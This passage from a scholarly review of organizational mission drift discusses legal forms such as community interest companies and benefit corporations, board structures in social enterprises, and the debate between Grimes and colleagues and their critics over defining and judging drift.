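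There is some evidence that better measures help. Wendy Smith and Marya Besharov studied the first decade, from 2000, of Digital Divide Data, a Cambodian enterprise that gives disadvantaged people jobs in information technology. According to Battilana, it tracked how many disadvantaged people it hired, how many scholarships they took up, and how many moved on to other jobs. It also appointed a full-time social mission director to monitor the figures. At one point the board saw from these figures that the enterprise had missed its social goals, and renewed its attention to them. This is only one enterprise, and the figures would have helped much less if its board had not wanted to know about such failures.

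### Legal forms

A founder who does not trust future directors can try to bind them by law. In 2005 the United Kingdom introduced the community interest company (CIC), a company form for social enterprises. The government's *Community interest companies guidance chapters* state that a CIC must have an asset lock. *Community interest companies*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that a CIC may not transfer assets for less than market value unless the transfer is to another asset-locked body or benefits the community. If the CIC closes, any surplus assets must go to another asset-locked body.

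A CIC with shareholders may pay dividends if its governing documents allow them, but the law caps the total, at 35 percent of profits according to Oliver Elliot, a British business-services firm. A further limit used to tie the dividend on each share to what investors had originally paid for it. The CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies*, a response to a consultation in 2013, records a proposal to drop that link and to raise the cap on performance-related interest to 20 percent. The government made both changes in 2014. It faced a trade-off, because looser limits help to attract the investors a growing enterprise needs but also give them more to gain from profit.

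These rules are good at stopping owners from taking the assets, but they do much less to control whom the company serves. A nursery set up as a CIC for poor families could raise its fees, fill its places with the children of lawyers, and spend all its profit on a better playground. It would have paid no dividend and given away no assets, but it would have drifted far from its original purpose. The regulator could object only if the nursery's activities no longer benefited a community, which is a much easier test to meet than serving the original families. Weisbrod's objection to relying on a ban on distributing profits applies here too, since the nursery still needs the income.

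The American benefit corporation is looser. Guazzaroni and Giuliani (2026), in *Evolution and trends in social enterprise governance*, note that it allows a company to pursue social objectives without strict limits on the profit it distributes. Directors must consider workers, communities and other interests as well as shareholders. But under the usual state laws, the beneficiaries cannot sue if directors neglect them, so enforcement rests mostly with shareholders, who may be the ones pressing for more profit.

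The legal form is different from B Corp certification, which the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that reach a threshold score on its social and environmental assessment. According to Battilana, certified companies must requalify every two years, a recurring check that the legal form lacks. But certification is voluntary, so a company that has lost interest can let it lapse. Michael Conger and co-authors studied 46 companies that went through certification or seriously considered it. Some then invested more in their social goals, mainly those whose founders were already open to changing the company's identity.

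Few enterprises may choose a special legal form. Founders have told Battilana that their lawyers and other business advisers still tend to steer them away from the new forms, partly because the advisers do not know them well. There is also little evidence that the forms prevent drift. Guazzaroni and Giuliani reviewed 78 articles on the governance of social enterprises, only three of them on the United States. They propose that asset locks and similar rules favor structures that put the mission above investor control, but they leave this for future studies to test.

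### Boards with both sides on them

Ebrahim and colleagues put particular weight on governing boards. The obvious precaution is to appoint directors from both the social and the commercial side, since they are the most likely to notice drift. Later research supports this only with conditions. *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals*, a conference paper by Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2018), found that work integration enterprises with diverse boards were more likely to suffer governance crises, which distracted directors from the two goals.

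A year later, the same team's *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2019) described boards that avoided this. On these boards, one side held most of the decision rights but systematically took the minority's view into account. This fits Young's model rather well, because the boards settled on one side and kept hearing from the other instead of trying to stay evenly balanced between them.

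The full study, *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2023), compared five work integration enterprises over time. It describes a protective board structure, which guarantees each side's representation and prevents sudden shifts in membership. Such a structure would have stopped the bankers in the earlier example from turning a majority of one into complete control. The study also describes how board leaders worked to narrow the gap between directors from different backgrounds and to keep the board and senior managers in agreement.

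Much of this work is rather ordinary. In a 2024 article for Stanford Social Innovation Review, Battilana, Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay describe Pierre Choux, who chaired the board of IDEES, a French enterprise in the temporary-work industry. Choux met directors individually between meetings, explained each group's views to the other, and invited senior managers to present their projects to the board. The directors regularly had dinner together after meetings. This approach plausibly helped, but it depends heavily on having someone like Choux, and a company's articles of association cannot guarantee a chair who is good at mediation.

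Some organizations manage the conflict between profit and purpose by alternating, giving a few years to each. In Pache and Zicari's *The Tightrope of Hybridity* (2025), an interview, Pache says that this works in the organizations the team observed, but that pursuing both goals at once is better. Anyone judging drift should take these swings into account, because an organization observed only in a profit year would seem to have abandoned its mission even if it was about to return to it.

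Five enterprises are too few to show how often protective structures work. The study also tracked whether boards and managers attended to both goals, which is only indirect evidence of whether the enterprises kept serving the people they were meant to serve. *Social or commercial innovation strategies in social enterprises at times of turbulence*, a survey of work integration enterprises, adds some evidence that boards matter. It found that in turbulent conditions, board members and outside stakeholders seemed to have some influence on whether innovation took a social or commercial direction, while administrative leaders had no significant influence.

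The wider literature is less encouraging. In their review, Guazzaroni and Giuliani found contradictory results on boards that represent many stakeholders. Such boards can make an organization more legitimate and open, but can also make its decisions slower and costlier. Of the 54 empirical articles in the review, 40 were purely qualitative and only nine used statistical methods alone, so the field has many detailed accounts of boards but few estimates of their effects.

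### Separation, selective coupling and more funders

An organization can also put its commercial work in a separate subsidiary, with its own managers and accounts. This suits the museum, whose shop and school visits have little to do with each other, but not a lender, which has no separate commercial work to move. Kate Cooney's 2006 case study describes an awkward case in between, an American nonprofit that ran businesses that also trained people on welfare. It was caught between the demands of business and training, because a business needs reliable workers who stay, while a training program is for people who need help and then leave. Separating the two on an organization chart would still leave them sharing the same people. Even where the separation is clean, the parent may come to rely on the subsidiary's profits, which makes the subsidiary another powerful funder.

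Pache and Filipe Santos described a different strategy in 2013, after studying four French work integration enterprises. The enterprises took some whole practices from the business world and others from the charity world, and actually carried them out. Pache and Santos call this selective coupling. An organization under conflicting demands might otherwise be expected to compromise, or to adopt some practices only for show. A workshop using selective coupling might register as a nonprofit and recruit local volunteers, as a charity would, while running its sites to a single commercial standard.

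This is a sensible way to satisfy two audiences, but it may not protect the mission. The enterprises with commercial origins adopted more of the social practices because they had more suspicion to overcome. Pache and Santos call this the "Trojan horse" pattern. The practices were real, but an outsider should not have taken them as proof of a social purpose.

Diversifying funding follows from resource dependence theory, because it makes an organization less dependent on any one funder. A charity that gets 80 percent of its income from one funder can hardly refuse it anything. If four funders supply 20 percent each, the charity can lose one and survive. The gain is smaller if all four are public agencies with the same targets, because the charity can still sell only one kind of work. Having four funders also means writing four sets of reports and satisfying more principal stakeholders, which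 is the accountability problem that Ebrahim and colleagues describe.

Many hybrids cannot choose among funders. Battilana cites research by Matthew Lee (2014), who found that new social ventures with commercial activity were less likely than others to secure outside funding. The organizations that most need a second funder may therefore struggle to find one.

Outsiders can also help an enterprise recover. IESE Insight reports a study by Tommaso Ramus and Antonino Vaccaro of two Italian social enterprises, one of which successfully combated drift. That enterprise looked for outside groups with social aims and relevant skills, then opened a dialogue with them. With only two cases, it is hard to know whether the dialogue caused the recovery or the enterprise was already determined to change and so more willing to talk. Still, the study gives some support to earlier scholars' complaint, which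 Wolf and Mair take up in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* (2019), that governance research has focused almost exclusively on boards and controls and neglected other ways of keeping an organization true to its mission.

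## 2019 and 2020: Drift as something outsiders perceive

In the work described so far, an organization drifts by changing what it does. A lender that drops its poor clients has drifted, even if outsiders find the change hard to see. Grimes and colleagues broke with this view in 2019 by defining mission drift as a discontinuity that outside audiences perceive between an organization's actions and its image.

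Organizational image is what outsiders regard as central and distinctive about an organization. Organizational identity is the members' own view. A mission defines why the organization should exist and how it should act, so it connects the organization's actions to both its image and its identity. Outsiders learn the mission from published statements, or infer it from years of consistent behaviour, and come to expect the organization to keep following it.

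Drift in this sense does not require a social purpose, so Grimes and colleagues apply the idea to all organizations, including companies that led people to expect one thing and then did another. Disney was known for family films when it released *Trenchcoat* in the early 1980s, and critics called the film's adult theme inappropriate for the company. JetBlue, an American airline, promised to bring humanity back to air travel and then became known for treating its passengers badly.

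### A change that nobody notices

Suppose a microfinance lender known for serving street sellers raises its minimum loan from $100 to $600 over three years but keeps the old photographs of street sellers in its annual report. Its donors never visit, and its investors look only at repayment. Each street seller it turns away knows only about their own refusal and may put it down to bad luck.

This lender has drifted by Cornforth's definition, because it has diverged from its main purpose, but not by Grimes and colleagues' definition, because no audience yet sees a break between its actions and its image. If a journalist publishes the loan sizes in the fourth year, the drift begins then by Grimes and colleagues' definition, even though the lender changes nothing that year.

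The two definitions can also differ when outsiders perceive drift but the organization has kept to its purpose. Some of BancoSol's critics held it to a more ambitious mission than it may ever have had. They perceived a discontinuity, which counts as drift under Grimes and colleagues' definition whether or not the bank had departed from its own purpose.

The perceptual definition is useful for studying reputation, since donors and customers can react only to what they notice. It is much less useful for finding out whether the poor still get loans. Grimes and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They ask what happens if employees "detect mission drift prior to external audiences", but by their definition there is no drift to detect until outsiders perceive it. They also suggest measuring drift by comparing an organization's actions with its published mission statement. This would detect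 the quiet lender's drift without consulting any audience, so it would measure drift in Cornforth's sense.

In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao described drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organization's actions and its identity. They had earlier written "image" instead of "identity". The new wording can include cases where employees notice drift before outsiders do, but it still excludes changes that nobody perceives.

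### From conflicting values to inconsistent action

Grimes and colleagues begin their account of how drift arises with what they call values-based complexity. An organization faces many values at once, from the wider society, its field and its own members, and these values interact, change and often conflict. Values guide what people pay attention to and try to achieve, so when several sets compete, members notice different problems and work toward different ends.

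One of their examples comes from a 2010 study of American liberal arts colleges by Matthew Kraatz, Marc Ventresca and Lijun Deng. The colleges adopted enrollment management, which looked like a mundane administrative improvement but exposed them to market values that conflicted with their older commitment to teaching. For example, an office that can predict which applicants will pay full fees has a reason to pursue them, even if nobody has decided that the college should care more about money.

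This kind of pressure makes an organization more likely to act inconsistently with its own earlier pattern. Cornforth had already traced drift to competing demands. Grimes and colleagues add that they expect the form of the inconsistent action to depend on mindfulness and resources.

Organizational mindfulness is the quality of an organization's attention to its surroundings. A mindful organization keeps questioning its expectations and looks out for weak or unusual signals. Royal Dutch Shell, for instance, has spent half a century planning for plausible futures as well as those it thinks probable. Leaders who understand the conflicting pressures on them can design a response and oversee it. When leaders are less attentive, members each respond as they think best. In the 1990s, activists exposed ethically questionable decisions in Nike's supply chain and pointed out that its leaders were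 only loosely involved in them.

Mindfulness therefore makes inconsistent action more coordinated, but Grimes and colleagues do not say that it makes such action less common. A mindful lender might plan its move to richer clients and still make it as fast as a careless one.

### Why abundance can cause drift

Resource discretion is leaders' freedom to allocate resources. Grimes and colleagues use it to predict whether inconsistent action will affect the core of the business or only its periphery. The core includes what the organization offers and whom it mainly serves, while the periphery includes administration, suppliers and the details of marketing.

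They expect a U-shaped relationship. Take a local history museum that costs $1 million a year to run. If $900,000 of that comes from a tourism agency that wants popular exhibitions, the museum has little discretion, and the agency can push it into changing its core. If many small sources just cover the costs, no funder can dictate to the director, but there is no spare money for new ventures, so any changes will probably be peripheral. If someone leaves the museum $20 million without conditions, a director who loves contemporary art can build a wing for it, and ten years later local history may occupy only two rooms.

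The left side of the U is resource dependence, while the right side is new and complicates the remedies that follow from Cornforth's account. An unrestricted legacy protects a charity from its funders' targets, but a large enough one also removes the discipline of having to choose. Grimes and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, which found that spare resources encourage less disciplined experimentation. They also give the example of America Online, whose record share price allowed its chief executive, Steve Case, to attempt to remake the company by buying Time Warner for $165 billion.

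The idea is plausible, but a manager can't use it to tell where the bottom of the U lies. The museum in the middle is also less secure than it looks, because losing one grant could make it dependent on whoever replaces the money. And the measure combines the amount of resources with leaders' freedom to redirect them, which don't always go together. For example, a $20 million endowment that the museum may spend only on school visits is large but inflexible. It would probably keep the museum fairly close to its mission, but it is hard to place on the curve.

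### Two separate judgments

Grimes and colleagues argue that outsiders who notice inconsistent action judge both its authenticity and its responsiveness. They judge authenticity by comparing the action with the organization's image, and responsiveness by comparing it with the demands of the organization's surroundings. An organization can do well on one and badly on the other.

Coordination mainly affects authenticity. When leaders appear to have planned a change, audiences are more likely to see it as an extension of what the organization already was. Google began with a mission to organize the world's information and later moved into robotics and biotechnology. Grimes and colleagues say that audiences saw these moves as deliberate additions to its identity. General Motors, by contrast, let its brands expand into one another's markets without a clear plan. Chevrolet sold some cars for about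 $15,000 and others for about $50,000, often more than the price of a Cadillac, the company's premium brand, and customers no longer knew what a Chevrolet was supposed to be.

Responsiveness depends more on whether the change reaches the core. Core changes are easier to see, and they draw attention to whatever made them necessary. Grimes and colleagues also cite a principle from cybernetics that a system needs about as much variety as its environment, which small adjustments may not provide. Liz Claiborne, a clothing company built around formal wear for professional women, tried piecemeal changes when American offices began to relax their dress codes in the 1990s, and it declined. Netflix changed its core by producing its own programs as well as distributing other people's.

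Together these claims imply four kinds of drift.

| | Core change | Peripheral change |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | More authentic, more responsive | More authentic, less responsive |
| Uncoordinated | Less authentic, more responsive | Less authentic, less responsive |

An organization that drifts in a coordinated way at its core may therefore gain support. Grimes and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier research, which treated drift as simply harmful. In *Drifting effectively* (2019), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the study, Grimes adds that it "does not advocate mission drift for its own sake".

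This benefit goes to the organization. Grimes and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether society gains too, and they warn that an organization trying to please everyone may underserve the people who matter most to its purpose, who may have little power. In their view, Yunus's accusation against microfinance lenders describes drift that is neither authentic nor responsive. But a lender that moved to richer clients under a well-publicized plan might seem authentic and responsive to its investors, even though the street seller would be no better off.

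### Mission work

Organizations do not have to accept these judgments. Grimes and colleagues use the term "mission work" for efforts to repair the connection between an organization's image and its actions. They expect organizations to begin with impression management, which takes fewer resources, and to change their governance only if that fails.

Their clearest example of the whole sequence is the Port Authority of New York, a public agency whose facilities include bus terminals. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich described in 1991 how it dealt with homelessness. At first the agency mostly tried to manage impressions, but its image kept getting worse. It then introduced new policies and formed partnerships meant to deal with homelessness itself.

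The methods available at each stage depend on the complaint. An organization that seems inauthentic can play the change down, justify it, or describe itself more broadly so that the change fits. Google bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion in 2012 and sold most of it for $2.91 billion two years later. It played down the purchase by explaining that it had mainly wanted the patents. Tesla described itself more broadly when it dropped "Motors" from its name. If words are not enough, leaders can tighten control, as Nike did with a code of conduct for suppliers, or separate the new activity from the old, as Disney did by releasing films aimed at adult audiences under the Touchstone name.

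An organization that seems unresponsive needs to show that it is paying attention. Oil companies do this by advertising alternative energy investments that form a small part of their business. A more substantial response is to give local units more authority or appoint a more varied board. Liz Claiborne eventually bought nearly 30 brands and gave them some autonomy.

Some of this is honest explanation and some is concealment, and the perceptual definition makes the two hard to tell apart. If the quiet lender persuades its donors that the change in loan sizes is trivial, it has reduced its drift in Grimes and colleagues' sense, even though it has drifted just as far in the ordinary sense and the drift is now harder to detect.

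### Illustrations rather than tests

*Anchors Aweigh* is a conceptual paper that supports its formal propositions with earlier research and short company histories but does not test them. In an article for the financial magazine Barron's, Grimes wrote that "we found that there is both good and bad mission drift", but the three researchers only argued that there could be both.

The company histories are a weak substitute for a test because the outcomes are already known. Netflix's changes look responsive because it prospered, while those of the video rental chain Blockbuster look peripheral and late because it collapsed, even though it started renting DVDs online in 2004. America Online's purchase of Time Warner was about as large a core change as a company can make, and people now remember it as a failure. A fair test would classify each change as core or peripheral before the company's outcome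 was known, and would measure what audiences thought at the time.

The order of mission work also needs testing. Grimes and colleagues derived it partly from the Port Authority study, so the same study can't confirm it. Their account of Disney doesn't obviously follow that order, since it goes straight from concern about films for mature audiences to a separate label.

### The objection from several missions

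The most direct criticism appeared in the same journal. In *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) welcomed the attempt at a general theory but said it rested on a "shaky foundation". All three knew the microfinance debate. Szafarz had written with Armendáriz on average loan size, and Wry with Zhao on lenders' trade-offs.

They mainly object that Grimes and colleagues treat a mission as one purpose that everyone understands and accepts. Many organizations have several purposes. In what Varendh-Mansson and colleagues call a segregated mission, different units pursue different purposes and deal with different outsiders. If the museum moved $100,000 from school visits to its shop, teachers would see drift, but the shop's suppliers would think the museum was finally taking its shop seriously, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the audience"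 perceives drift.

Organizations that combine several purposes into a whole, which the critics call an integrated mission, pose a different problem. The critics give the example of a nanotechnology startup that puts more effort into scientific research. An observer might conclude that it is drifting away from selling technology, or that it is investing in products it will sell later. Which conclusion is right depends on how the startup's two goals are supposed to fit together, and observers may disagree about that.

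In *Beyond hybridity*, Grimes and colleagues answer that their original article already dealt with this. They say their critics borrow from research on hybrids a distinction between organizations with one purpose and those with two or more, and that their own theory goes beyond it. The reply's title indicates that they think all organizations have to cope with complex values.

The reply is partly persuasive. The 2019 article never says that a mission must contain only one purpose. It describes mission statements as setting out a "broad set of purposes", and its model starts from conflicting values. But facing many values is different from having many missions, which the article says little about. It also says that an organization's image forms as outsiders reach a consensus about what to expect. If a lender's donors think it is a charity and its investors think it is a bank, there is no such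 consensus, so it is unclear which image the lender's actions should match. The critics seem to be right on this point.

### Conflicting values as protection

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also think the first step of the model may be the reverse of what happens in organizations with several missions. Grimes and colleagues expect conflicting values to produce inconsistent action, but the critics argue that an organization can keep two goals only if somebody around it cares about each. In a French recycling workshop, the social workers object when production takes up all the workers' hours. If the social workers left, the workshop would have fewer conflicting values but would probably drift faster. The critics cite Battilana and her co-authors' work on these enterprises, and Smith and Besharov's account of "guardrails" that stop one set of interests from dominating.

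Both sides could be right, because inconsistent actions do not always amount to drift. Suppose the workshop cuts training in one year, when its bankers complain, and restores it the next, when its social workers complain. It has departed from its previous pattern twice and still has both goals. If this continues for ten years, the conflict will have made the workshop's conduct less steady but its dual mission safer. To distinguish this from real drift, a researcher would have to observe the workshop long enough to see whether the changes reverse.

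### Whether deliberate change is drift

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues object that Grimes and colleagues blur the line between drift and strategic change by counting deliberate, coordinated change as drift. Google's move into robotics, for example, looks to most people like strategy. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues say earlier research treated drift as slow, unintended and often recognized only afterwards. If planned changes count too, it is not clear what the word "drift" adds.

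This would be a stronger objection if the critics kept to it. Later in the same article they describe microfinance lenders' conversion to for-profit status as a case of "intentional drift". The definition that Szafarz had earlier proposed with Armendáriz also covers a lender that takes on better-off clients because they are profitable, which sounds like a decision. A definition that excluded all deliberate change would clear any board that abandoned its mission on purpose.

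*From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) separates the unintended process from mission drift by calling it practice drift. Practice drift grows out of tensions in daily work, and an organization's members don't intend, notice or want it. It may not affect the mission. This is nearly the reverse of the 2019 definition, which requires outsiders to notice. If the lender's loan officers slip toward larger loans without realizing it, that is practice drift. A change that its managers chose and hid is neither practice drift nor mission drift as Grimes and colleagues define it, though Cornforth's definition covers both cases.

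### Whether intention earns forgiveness

The sharpest empirical disagreement is over whether audiences judge intentional changes more harshly than accidental ones. Grimes and colleagues predict that audiences will find a coordinated change less inauthentic because it looks intentional. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues predict the opposite for organizations that have a single mission or keep several missions in separate units. They cite research on violated expectations suggesting that people notice deliberate departures more readily and are more likely to overlook or forgive accidental ones. They expect intention to help mainly when an organization has combined its missions and can show that the change is consistent with how those missions fit together.

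Microfinance partly supports each side. Lenders chose to become for-profit companies, and Yunus condemned them for it, as the critics would predict. But the critics also report that the condemnation receded once lenders argued that they needed investors' money to reach more poor people, which is the kind of justification that Grimes and colleagues describe as part of mission work.

Outsiders' judgments may depend largely on whether the change takes something away. Google's users could still search after the company began building robots. A street seller whose lender moves to richer clients loses her loan, and learning that the board planned the move carefully probably won't make her think better of the board. Armendáriz and Szafarz's distinction between adding and replacing clients in loan portfolios may also matter here. An experiment could test this by giving people accounts of the same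 lender that differ only in whether the change was planned and whether existing clients lost their loans.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also doubt that changes to the core turn out as well as Grimes and colleagues suggest, though they accept that very low and very high resource discretion can lead to such changes. Research on organizational survival, including a 1984 article by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, finds that changing the core greatly raises the risk of failure. Grimes and colleagues take their description of the core from that article. The two claims are compatible, since an audience can admire a bold change at a company that later goes bankrupt, but an organization considering such a change would want to know about both.

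*Beyond mission drift* (2023), another conceptual paper, takes a different direction. It suggests that social enterprises fail to make deliberate and exclusive choices between their goals. If so, it may be a mistake to look for the moment when an enterprise abandoned one goal for the other, because it may never have decided which goal had priority.
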